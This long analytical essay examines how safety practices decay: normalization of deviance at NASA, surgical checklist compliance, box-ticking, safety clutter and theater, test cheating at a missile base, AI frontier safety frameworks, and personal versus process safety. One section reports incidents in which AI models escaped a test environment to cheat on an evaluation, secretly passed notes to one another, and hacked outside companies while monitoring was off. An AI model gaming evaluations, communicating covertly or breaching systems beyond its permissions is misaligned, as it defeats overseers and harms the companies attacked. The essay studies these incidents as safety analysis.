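This evidence has an obvious weakness, because people rarely study the history of an organization's decisions closely except after a disaster. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes a Harvard Business Review article in which researchers report that near misses preceded "every disaster and business crisis we studied". That tells us little unless we also know how many near misses occurred in organizations that had no disaster. Sandman asks whether the tank that blew up had more near misses in earlier years than the tanks that didn't. If it had no more than the others, its near misses weren't much of a warning.

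Vaughan's own research gives good evidence for this objection. The commission was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it had requested only those charts. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had accepted known flaws throughout the vehicle under a procedure it wrote before the first flight, reasoning that an experimental craft could never be free of risk. If a different part had failed, investigators would have found similar signed acceptances for that part. Hindsight also shaped the choice of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference before the launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

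Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by going through the decisions in the order NASA made them. This helps explain why each one seemed reasonable at the time, but she still chose to study the boosters because they had failed. To know whether normalization predicts disaster, researchers would need to find some organizations where standards are drifting and others where they aren't, then wait to see which have accidents.

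Vaughan (2024) gives a partial answer in her later book, *Dead Reckoning*, where she treats air traffic control as a "negative case" because the system mostly gets things right. One success is useful for comparison, but she chose this case by its outcome too. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing, and the investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger. Columbia Magazine reports that a woman at a NASA luncheon afterward told Vaughan, in tears, "I can't believe we did this again". A second accident with similar findings, seven years after Vaughan published her book on Challenger, is stronger evidence than a single case, but she worked on the investigation herself.

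The objection weakens the other two lines of evidence much less. The near-miss experiments compared people who had learned of a near miss with people who hadn't, and the participants weren't chosen because of a disaster. The 3/n bound doesn't depend on hindsight, since anyone at NASA could have calculated it the day before the launch. Both lines of evidence show that people overrate a safe record, but they don't show how often this ends in catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues say the same of their three cases.

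### Do disclosed incidents become routine?

AI developers now have their own run of near misses, several of which they have made public. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) summarizes the main ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. They had been passing notes to one another for months and had also broken into a second company. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

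These incidents weren't all the result of normalization. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face, which looks more like a missed signal than one people reviewed and accepted. The missing safeguards are closer to normalization. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Companies presumably do this to measure everything a model can do. If someone formally approved the exception each time because earlier tests had gone well, it would work much like a NASA waiver.

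The record of public releases can also be misleading. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies themselves use the model. Years of safe public use with safeguards on are weak evidence that a company can safely run a stronger model internally with safeguards off.

Regular disclosure could sharpen concern, because it gets around structural secrecy. Everyone who worked on the boosters knew about the O-rings, but the outside regulators didn't hear that they were a serious problem. People who weren't part of the earlier decisions can judge the latest incident by what they think is acceptable, instead of by last month's incident. These incidents also harmed other companies, and in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments that kind of detail prevents reassurance.

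On the other hand, each disclosed incident that stops short of catastrophe can reassure people, because nobody knows how often such incidents become catastrophes. After 20 of them, the public might well conclude that escaped agents are merely a nuisance. By the same arithmetic as before, 20 harmless escapes couldn't rule out a one-in-seven chance that an escape ends in disaster. People who read the disclosures may also get used to their vocabulary, as NASA's managers got used to the word "catastrophe".

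No study has measured which effect is stronger for AI incidents. OpenAI's second pause suggests that, as of September, the company did not treat escapes as routine. It also means that whatever OpenAI changed after the first pause did not prevent another escape. NASA's engineers had a similar experience with the boosters. A repair followed by a few undamaged flights persuaded them that they had solved the problem.

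How a company writes up an incident probably matters as much as whether it publishes a report. Dwelling on how quickly staff contained the agent encourages readers to think of the incident as a disaster avoided. The report could instead explain what the agent would have reached if nobody had noticed for another day, and whether it was stopped by design or by luck. The clearest warning sign would be a company reporting that an escape was acceptable because it was no worse than the last one.

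## When does a checklist or safety procedure become a formality?

NASA's engineers took their reviews seriously and still argued themselves into accepting a growing danger. In other workplaces, people stop following a procedure that officially remains in place. The surgical safety checklist is a good case for studying this because researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted it and have also watched operating teams to see whether they carry it out.

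The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team confirms the 19 items aloud at three points, which takes a few minutes in all. At the "sign in", before the anesthetic, they check things like the patient's identity and allergies. At the "time out", before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing.

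### Eight hospitals and a province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from London and Seattle to rural Tanzania. The results were striking, and hospitals around the world quickly adopted it. Ontario's health ministry decided to publish how often each hospital used the checklist, which pushed nearly every hospital in the province to adopt it within about two years. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment and compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals.

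| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario could have been due to chance, but that doesn't make the checklist useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured fall was real, about 60 fewer patients died in those three months, a large benefit for a few minutes of talking. The interval does exclude a fall close to the halving of deaths at the eight hospitals.

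Later studies have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce complications after surgery. *Point prevalence of surgical checklist use in Europe* covered 45,591 patients in 426 hospitals and found that those whose teams had used a checklist had 16% lower odds of dying in hospital, though hospitals that use checklists may be better in other ways. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that the checklist saves lives, and Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the evidence is too weak to be sure.

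### Tired teams, a poor start or weak studies?

The timing of the Ontario results is evidence against the idea that teams grew tired of the checklist. Urbach and colleagues counted outcomes from the fourth to the sixth month after each hospital adopted it. If teams had started well and then lost interest, the result should have depended on which months were counted, but shorter and longer periods gave similar results. The study could still have missed an effect that lasted only a few weeks. Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week of the checklist's use, and they wrote that how long the benefit lasts needed more study.

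Poor introduction of the checklist fits the facts better. Each of the eight hospitals had a local investigator in charge and a full-time data collector, and identified weaknesses in its own practice before it started. Ontario required no formal team training. Haugen (2019) calls the quality of implementation a decisive factor in whether checklists work. In an earlier trial led by Haugen, two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had used some kind of special intervention or educational program.

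Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with before the hospital introduced the checklist, patients' odds of dying were less than a quarter as high when teams completed it and about 1.6 times as high when they skipped it. These figures are weaker evidence for completing the checklist than they seem, because skipping it shouldn't leave patients worse off than they were before, when no team used it. Teams probably skipped it most often in emergencies, when the patient was already in serious danger.

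Weak study designs also explain part of the gap. Both main studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group. Staff at the eight hospitals knew researchers were tracking their results, and people often work better when someone is watching. The drop in complications didn't depend on whether a researcher was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. Smaller studies can also mislead if only the favorable ones are published. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, when about five hospitals should show a significant change in either direction by chance. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

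Results from individual hospitals in the first study suggest two ways the checklist might have worked. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, such as counting sponges and confirming the patient's identity. At one hospital in a rich country, staff already completed all six for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, because of either the new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or something other than the checklist. At one of the poorer hospitals, the cause is easier to see. Staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% with it, and the share of patients with infected wounds fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

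The second kind of benefit depends very little on vigilance. Three of the hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, and once this became routine, patients were better protected even when the team read the checklist without paying attention. The checklist probably saves some lives, though fewer than the first study suggested, and nobody has a good estimate of how many. It probably saves more where it corrects a specific lapse than where it is simply imposed as a requirement.

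### What observers saw

In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), researchers watched 294 operations in five British hospitals, where the checklist is mandatory. Teams attempted the time out in 87% of operations and the sign out in 9%. They communicated everything on the list in only 55% of the time outs they attempted, so fewer than half of all operations had a complete time out. In *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, teams also started the checklist in over 90% of cases but completed the sign out in fewer than half.

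Repetition can't explain the difference between 87% for the time out and 9% for the sign out, because both come up equally often. The time out happens when everybody is in the room and nobody can start without the others, whereas the sign out happens when the surgeon may have left and the staff are preparing for the next patient. Staff also attempted the time out in 42% of operations at one hospital and 100% at another, while surgical specialty made no measurable difference. This suggests that use of the checklist depends more on how each hospital runs its operating rooms than on a general human tendency to tire of lists.

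Official figures show none of this. Ontario's hospitals never reported less than 98% compliance overall after June 2010. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL)* (2023) reports 97.5% to 100% compliance at one hospital in every period between 2013 and 2019, including a completed checklist for all 7,548 operations in 2016. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, is skeptical of figures like these.

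### Ticking the box before the operation

In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe how a hospital can record checklist steps that staff haven't done. They watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and asked the nurses about the form that records whether the team has done the checklist. While the team was still anaesthetising a patient, one nurse showed them the screen with every box already ticked, including those for steps that would come hours later. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs" at the end of an operation, but the debrief boxes were always ticked.

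The nurses had good reasons. If one of them left a box blank, the computer system returned it as an error, sometimes three weeks later, when nobody could remember what had happened. The error might also go to a nurse who hadn't been in the room for that step. The form had a "no" option, but most nurses didn't think they could really use it, and one wrote that the chart couldn't be completed without a "yes". They also had no authority over the surgeons whose behavior they were recording, and some surgeons could be hostile when questioned. The hospital wanted 100% of its charts complete, and the province linked funding decisions to the compliance figure, which nobody audited.

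The ticks stopped being informative because managers checked the form but nobody checked the operation. This isn't habituation, since the nurses knew the debrief hadn't happened and a more striking form wouldn't have told them anything new. The clinicians among the researchers weren't surprised by the findings, which suggests that the practice had become normal well beyond these nurses. Among other remedies, Facey and colleagues propose that hospitals stop requiring staff to record checklist use.

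Pressure to fill in the form does make forms more complete. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) describes a Croatian hospital where staff completed 78% of the items on the average form. This rose to 95% after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an internal audit. Staff could answer each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so a nurse could complete the form and still record that the team had skipped a step. But the researchers scored only whether someone had answered, a measure on which the Canadian hospital would have done very well, so the rise doesn't show that teams skipped fewer steps.

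### A card for every task

In a smaller ritual of the same kind, construction workers pause before starting a task to fill in a card, often called a "Take 5", listing the hazards and what to do about them. In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), one employers' representative explained that the official documents on how to do each job safely had grown to 60 or 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies added a card that covered the same material but kept the documents too.

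In 2022, Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Andrew Rae reported a study of a large construction project that alternated between requiring the cards, making them optional and banning them. The researchers observed and interviewed workers throughout. They looked for each way the cards might prevent accidents and found no evidence for any of them, whether by improving planning, making workers more careful during the task, teaching them about hazards, or giving managers useful information. The workers who thought the cards helped said they helped other people, such as newcomers.

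This evidence is unusually direct because hardly anyone removes a safety ritual to see what happens. Without the cards, workers should have become less careful if the cards had built vigilance, or more careful if the cards had used it up, but the researchers found neither change. However, they studied only one project and observed how people worked instead of counting injuries, which would have been far too rare to compare. The trial would probably have missed a rare benefit, such as a card making one worker in ten thousand notice an unsecured load.

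### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer an explanation for why companies keep a card that does so little, without assuming stupidity or bad faith. "Safety work" is everything an organization does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training and forms. "The safety of work" is whether people get hurt. Because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, companies use evidence of safety work instead. For example, a manager can show 400 completed cards but can't show that nobody will fall off the scaffold next month.

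They divide safety work into four kinds. The examples here apply their scheme to hospitals and AI developers.

| Kind | What it does | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Lets people affirm to each other that safety matters | Posters for a patient-safety week | A talk on catastrophic risk at a staff meeting |
| Demonstrated | Persuades outsiders that the organization is safe | A published compliance rate | A published framework or safety report |
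| Administrative | Sets rules and procedures for how others do their work | The surgical checklist | A requirement to run certain tests before release |
| Physical | Changes the equipment or surroundings | Gas connectors that fit only the right supply | Access controls that keep thieves from model weights |

Only physical safety work changes the danger directly. The other three kinds depend on people, who can comply without changing what they do. Yet Rae and Provan argue that an organization may need safety work even when it prevents no injuries, because regulators, clients and the public would not let the organization operate without it. By that argument, ticking the box for the debrief was useful because it satisfied the ministry. The trouble came from using the same record both to demonstrate safety and to check administrative safety work, since a hospital that used it honestly as a check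 would have looked worse to the ministry.

I would add, and Rae and Provan's argument allows, that staff who know a form is for outsiders can give it less attention and save more for the work. The danger is that they forget which forms are for outsiders and give too little attention to the ones that matter for safety.

### How clutter builds up

Safety clutter is safety work that doesn't make the work itself any safer. According to *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, Rae and colleagues introduced the term in 2018 and described three ways clutter accumulates. Duplication adds a second activity that does the same job as the first, such as a card added on top of an unread document. Generalization applies a rule beyond the place where it made sense, so that office staff follow a procedure for people who work at heights. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into pages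 of detail.

Clutter is also much easier to add than to remove. An accident creates pressure to act, and adding a form is a quick response, but no comparable event prompts anyone to remove one. A manager who drops a form and then has an accident will have to explain the decision, whereas nobody has to explain an hour a week of wasted time spread over 200 people. One contractor told Lim and colleagues about a company that could see every vehicle's location live but still made drivers fill in a form about their journey. Another had four or five outside auditors a year, who disagreed about what its safety system should contain, so the company kept changing it.

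Construction firms helped fund that research, and they have an interest in less paperwork. But some of the sharpest complaints came from a union representative, who said he could remember perhaps the first five pages of a 32-page safety document, and a regulator, who called some of the paperwork a "tick and flick".

Raheemy and colleagues, who held three focus groups and visited 11 building sites, prefer to apply the word "clutter" to parts of an activity rather than the whole. For example, a briefing can be useful for ten minutes and clutter for the next twenty. Some activities have no value however well people do them, but most have something worth keeping. This makes clutter hard to remove, because cutting a meeting that looks useless may also cut the one useful conversation in it.

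Clutter matters for catastrophes mainly because the forms take time that supervisors need for planning the controls for high-risk jobs. It could also falsely reassure people, if a complete file makes them assume that someone has dealt with the hazard. Both effects seem likely, but Raheemy and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to claim that clutter causes serious injuries. Lim and colleagues add that the effects of removing clutter are untested. The card trial is a partial exception, and it found no sign that removal did harm.

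### Theater and its uses

Clutter wastes effort whether or not it reassures anyone, whereas safety theater makes people feel or look safe without reducing the danger. The idea comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who popularized "security theater" for measures such as airport checks that reassure travelers more than they hinder terrorists. He argued that feeling secure and being secure can each occur without the other.

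Schneier later conceded that security theater can be useful. In a 2007 essay, he defended the electronic tags that some hospitals put on newborns, which set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of the ward. Strangers almost never abduct babies from hospitals, so the tags prevent very little. But they are cheap, and they bring parents' exaggerated fear closer to the real risk, so new parents can get some rest.

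This defense works only for people who are more frightened than they should be. People who work with a tail risk every day are more likely to fear it too little, since most of them have worked for a long time without ever seeing the disaster. Reassuring them makes this worse, so a safety report that helps calm an anxious public could make the staff who wrote it more complacent.

Rituals may dull people's reactions more directly. In a 2017 experiment, Nicholas Hobson, Devin Bonk and Michael Inzlicht had people practice an invented ritual, a fixed series of arbitrary actions, at home for a week. In the laboratory, the participants did a task that demanded quick, controlled responses before and after performing the ritual, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. When people make a mistake in such a task, the brain produces a characteristic electrical signal within about a tenth of a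 second. That signal was weaker after the participants performed the ritual.

The brain recordings are a reason to test whether safety rituals dull attention at work, but they are little evidence that they do. Participants didn't make more mistakes after the ritual, so the weaker signal did no measurable harm. The researchers took it as a sign that rituals help people cope with anxiety about failing, which could help a surgeon. The ritual also consisted of meaningless movements, while someone who reads a checklist aloud is supposed to be thinking about blood loss and allergies. And reacting to one's own slip a moment after pressing the wrong key is very different from noticing that a command will delete a database. A useful experiment for workplaces would have some reviewers perform a real safety ritual before a shift and others not, then compare how many planted dangers each group caught.

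### Perfect scores at a missile base

American officers who stand ready to launch nuclear missiles used to take monthly written tests on their codes, weapon systems and launch procedures. The pass mark was 90%. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting each other the answers. Within weeks it suspended about half of the base's launch officers for cheating or for knowing about it. Investigators had come across the cheating while looking into illegal drugs.

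Most of these officers could apparently have passed without help. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said they felt they had to score 100% because commanders used the results to decide whom to promote. A test meant to confirm that everyone was competent had become a way to compete for promotion, and one wrong answer could hurt an officer's career. Officers took the test every month, so the pressure was constant.

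A little arithmetic shows how much such a test loses. Suppose that nine officers in ten really know the material, and that an officer who does gets a perfect score 95% of the time. An officer who doesn't will manage it only 20% of the time. A perfect score then raises a commander's confidence in an officer from 90% to

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98%.

If answers are circulating and the weak officers get perfect scores 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 90.5%. The commander has learned almost nothing from the scores, even though the average has gone up. The scores looked excellent for as long as the cheating lasted, much like the compliance rates in Ontario.

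James insisted that the cheating had not endangered the nuclear mission, since the officers also faced simulator exercises and outside inspections. If so, those other checks protected the mission. The Air Force afterward made the monthly tests pass or fail, which kept them frequent but removed much of the reason to cheat. That is some evidence that people cheat when somebody counts their scores and treats anything below perfect as a failure, rather than simply because tests are frequent.

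### Promises that nobody can break

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks are at least partly demonstrated safety work, since the companies publish them for outsiders to read. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI assessed what twelve of these frameworks commit the companies to, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one company has already written down.

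Vague wording is often the weak point. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only that it may consider a pause has kept its promise whether or not it pauses. The form at the Canadian hospital had the same defect, since in practice it had only one possible answer. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because words like "severe" have no measurable meaning on their own. Several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors', so standards could slip across the whole industry.

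Independent checks are scarce as well. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Some commitments weakened between versions, and without a published explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had changed them because it had learned something or only because they were inconvenient.

These scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring involved judgment and covered only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The standard they used comes largely from an earlier proposal by some of SaferAI's own people, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's preferred approach. AI developers have had a few years to write their procedures, while nuclear operators have had decades. The assessment is from 2025,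 and at least one company, Anthropic, has rewritten its framework since then.

Laws that make frameworks binding could have a perverse effect. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also to make promises that nobody could prove it had broken. Ontario had a similar problem when it published compliance rates, because hospitals complied with the part that the province could see.

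Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organizations using AI can keep human oversight in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to question a system's recommendations. The paper is an opinion piece without new data, but its description fits the nurses well. They had no authority over the surgeons and often hadn't seen the step they were signing for. Among other remedies, the paper suggests having people justify important decisions in their own words, which is at least harder to do in advance than ticking a box.

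### Did a report ever change a launch?

Stelling and colleagues could only read what companies publish, but David Robinson saw how 12 of OpenAI's safety reports were produced because he led the work on them. He complains that launches leave too little room for care, and OpenAI replies that it keeps improving its safety measures. Both can be true, since a company can improve its safeguards every month and still rush its launches. The more basic question is whether any of the 12 reports changed what OpenAI released, and neither statement addresses it.

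Even an accurate, thorough report is a formality if the company would have acted the same way had the findings been worse, for example by launching anyway. OpenAI's two pauses in training don't show whether reports change its decisions, because both followed an actual incident.

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. Facey and colleagues knew that the boxes were meaningless because the nurse had ticked them before the surgeon made a cut. Similarly, a report that staff finish after the company has fixed the launch date and briefed the press probably did not affect any decision. The report would be more convincing if the company had written down beforehand which test results would delay the launch, and if the testers had handed over their findings while it was still easy to delay.

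A company could also keep a log of what each report changed. An entry might record that testers found a way around a safeguard, that the company delayed the release by two weeks to fix it, and that the same method failed when retested. Someone outside the launch team would need to check the entries against dated drafts, or the log could become one more form to fill in. A log with no changes wouldn't prove that the reports were a formality, because the models might all have been safe enough to release. But that explanation would be harder to believe if the reports described serious problems.

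Some reports may improve safety before anyone writes them. Engineers who know that a test is coming may fix a weakness months ahead, just as three of the hospitals in the first checklist study moved their antibiotics to the operating room. The final report would then be reassuring and the launch would go ahead on time, as would also happen if nobody had cared about safety. Outsiders can't tell from the final report which of these happened, but an auditor who had the earlier test results could.

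## Does attention to everyday safety protect against disasters?

Even a procedure that people carry out carefully may deal only with small dangers. Many companies that run dangerous plants have assumed this hardly matters, because habits that prevent a crushed finger should also prevent an explosion. If so, an AI developer that works hard on ordinary errors and misuse is also guarding against catastrophe, even if nobody there thinks about it. If not, the same work could draw attention away from rarer dangers or give false reassurance about them.

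Safety engineers distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from injuries such as falls, cuts and strains, for example by having them hold the handrail. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained so that a plant doesn't burn, explode or release poison, for example by checking that a relief valve opens at the right pressure.

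### The accident triangle

The idea that attention to everyday safety protects against disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied insurance records and published his conclusions in 1931. For every major injury, he counted 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Bayona and colleagues recount in *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same...* (2024) that Bird used the triangle in 1966 to argue that minor and major accidents have similar causes and that how badly someone gets hurt is a matter of luck. Many companies concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom of the triangle would also reduce major injuries.

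Attention to everyday safety plausibly prevents some serious accidents. Tripping over a loose cable might bruise a worker's knee at ground level but can be fatal beside an unguarded edge, and tidying up the cables prevents both accidents. But tidying cables doesn't fix a corroded pipe, and a refinery could go a year without a sprained ankle while pressure was rising in one of its tanks.

National statistics are evidence against a fixed ratio of minor to serious injuries. *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries & fatalities* (Cooper, 2019) compared British figures from 1986 to 2018. Minor injuries that kept people off work fell by about 66%, but deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. Part of the fall in minor injuries came from two changes to the government's reporting rules, the second of which alone removed about 29,000 cases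 in a year. But American construction shows a similar pattern, with the rate of nonfatal injuries falling steeply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate leveled off.

These trends suggest that whatever companies did to prevent minor injuries did little to prevent serious ones, or that something else was making serious injuries more common at the same time. They don't prove that minor and serious accidents have nothing in common.

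### Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated how BP managed safety at its American refineries. *Linking OII and RMP Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had emphasized personal safety and greatly improved it, but had not emphasized process safety. BP took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". Unlike the ticked boxes at the Canadian hospital, BP's figures reflected a real drop in ordinary injuries, which made the mistake easier to make.

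Five years later, on April 20, 2010, senior managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean-owned rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to make a worker miss a day of work. A few hours into the visit, the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people.

*Management walk-arounds* (Hopkins, 2011) uses the managers' visit to the Deepwater Horizon to examine a common safety ritual. Many companies want senior managers to spend time with frontline workers, and some set a yearly number of visits in the managers' performance agreements. Visiting managers often talk about safety, but too often they take it to mean "slips, trips and falls". Hopkins argues that the managers on the Deepwater Horizon made this mistake despite the best of intentions. They attended to slipping hazards, harnesses and dropped objects, but didn't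 examine the signs of trouble in the well.

The managers were looking for hazards and found some, so this wasn't habituation. Part of the explanation may be that a visitor can see a worn harness at a glance but can't interpret a pressure reading without knowing what it should be. Asking about the harness is also less likely to embarrass a manager than asking a drilling crew to explain its test results.

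Companies also have financial reasons to favor personal safety. Elliott and colleagues point out that fewer injuries soon lower the cost of compensating workers, while the savings from avoiding an explosion are uncertain and may take many years to appear. They quote Hopkins, who argued in earlier work on a fire at an Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, that firms attend to what they measure at the expense of what they don't. Even when firms plan for rare, severe events, they may not be planning for accidents. HSE's *Preventing catastrophic events in construction*, a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that large builders often considered unlikely, costly risks, but that most of these were purely commercial, such as suddenly losing a major customer.

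Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon show that a company can have a good injury record and still have a disaster, but not that BP's work on injuries made either disaster more likely. BP might have neglected process safety anyway, and investigators don't look for refineries with low injury rates that never exploded.

### A test on 1,086 chemical plants

Elliott and colleagues were able to include plants that had no serious chemical accidents. American plants that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals had to report any serious chemical accidents over a five-year period to the Environmental Protection Agency. Many of them also reported workers' injuries and illnesses to the federal workplace safety agency. The researchers matched the two sets of records by name and address for 1996 to 2000, which gave them 1,086 plants with an average of 3.4 injuries or illnesses a year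 per 100 workers.

They separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a low injury rate is *sufficient*, so plants with few injuries also have few chemical accidents. The second is that it is only *necessary*, so plants with many injuries have more chemical accidents, but a low rate doesn't make a plant safe.

The first comparison seems to contradict both.

| Chemical accident at the plant, 1996–2000 | Plants that had one | Their yearly injuries per 100 workers | Yearly injuries per 100 workers at the other plants |
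|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that injured someone | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Accident with a death, an evacuation, people sheltering indoors, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 of property damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

Plants with the more damaging accidents had injury rates about 24% lower than the rest, mostly because of the kind of work they do. Poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries but large amounts of material that can explode. The difference is therefore not proof that plants that look safe become complacent.

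To compare plants more fairly, the researchers gave each one a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the legal reporting threshold had to be doubled to reach the largest amount on site, then added up the counts. A plant with four times the threshold for one chemical and twice the threshold for another scored 2 + 1 = 3. After they adjusted for this score, injury rates no longer had a statistically significant association with either kind of accident. Plants with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone, but that could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). The same faint pattern appeared when the researchers looked at food manufacturers and chemical manufacturers separately.

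Elliott and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the first claim and gave limited support to the second. Even that may overstate the support for the second, since a worker hurt in a chemical accident would presumably also appear in the plant's injury count, which would automatically link the two figures.

The study could also have missed a real benefit. If the half of the plants with the fewest injuries had a third fewer damaging accidents than the other half, the 53 plants with such accidents would split about 21 to 32. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. So the data rule out only a very strong connection between everyday safety and chemical accidents, and a weaker but still useful one remains possible.

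Most of these accidents were also far less severe than Texas City. Only three of the 1,086 plants had an accident that killed someone, so even five years of national records can't show whether everyday safety predicts the worst accidents.

### Zero accidents on building sites

Some companies extend the triangle's logic and aim for zero accidents. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, defend this aim as a commitment based on the assumption that all accidents are preventable, and describe it as a process rather than a target. In practice, companies often track progress by counting injuries, and the usual American count weights a death the same as a cut that needs stitches.

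Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, asked whether zero policies go with fewer serious accidents. They took the 20 largest British contractors and judged from the companies' websites that nine had a zero policy and 11 didn't. From 2011 to 2015, the zero group had 4 deaths and 214 major injuries, and the other group had no deaths and 135 major injuries. The zero group also did more work, but per billion pounds of turnover it still had about 7 deaths or major injuries, compared with about 6 in the other group. The best account of these figures is in a hostile critique, Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020).

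Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers were marginally more likely to have a serious accident on a zero site, but urged caution. That caution is warranted because the numbers are very small. The published rates imply that the zero group did roughly 58% of the work, so even if the policy made no difference, all four deaths would have fallen in that group about one time in nine (0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11).

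Neucom, a firm of accident investigators, raises a more damaging objection. It works out that three of the four deaths must have happened at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, whose board had adopted a zero policy that may never have reached many of its sites. If the company is moved to the other group, that group has three deaths and the zero group has one. A company's website doesn't show what happens on its building sites, and another contractor's safety director admitted that his company's version of zero harm was "a form of window dressing for clients". The study therefore gives almost no evidence that zero policies cause harm. It does count against the idea that they greatly reduce serious accidents, although a policy that exists only on a website wouldn't be expected to reduce them.

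The Laing O'Rourke case is more informative than the comparison. John Green, a senior safety manager there, rejected zero policies and told Construction Manager, a trade magazine, that research hadn't found a correlation between eliminating minor accidents and preventing deaths. Neucom quotes him as saying that the projects where the men died "were performing well on safety" and that fatalities always come as a surprise. In one case, concrete panels toppled onto a worker in a factory, one weighing 11 tons. The court heard that the factory had more panels than it could handle and that the man had been afraid to work alone. People on the shop floor had raised concerns. Whatever figures made the projects look safe evidently didn't reflect these warnings about heavy panels.

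### When small accidents do share a cause with large ones

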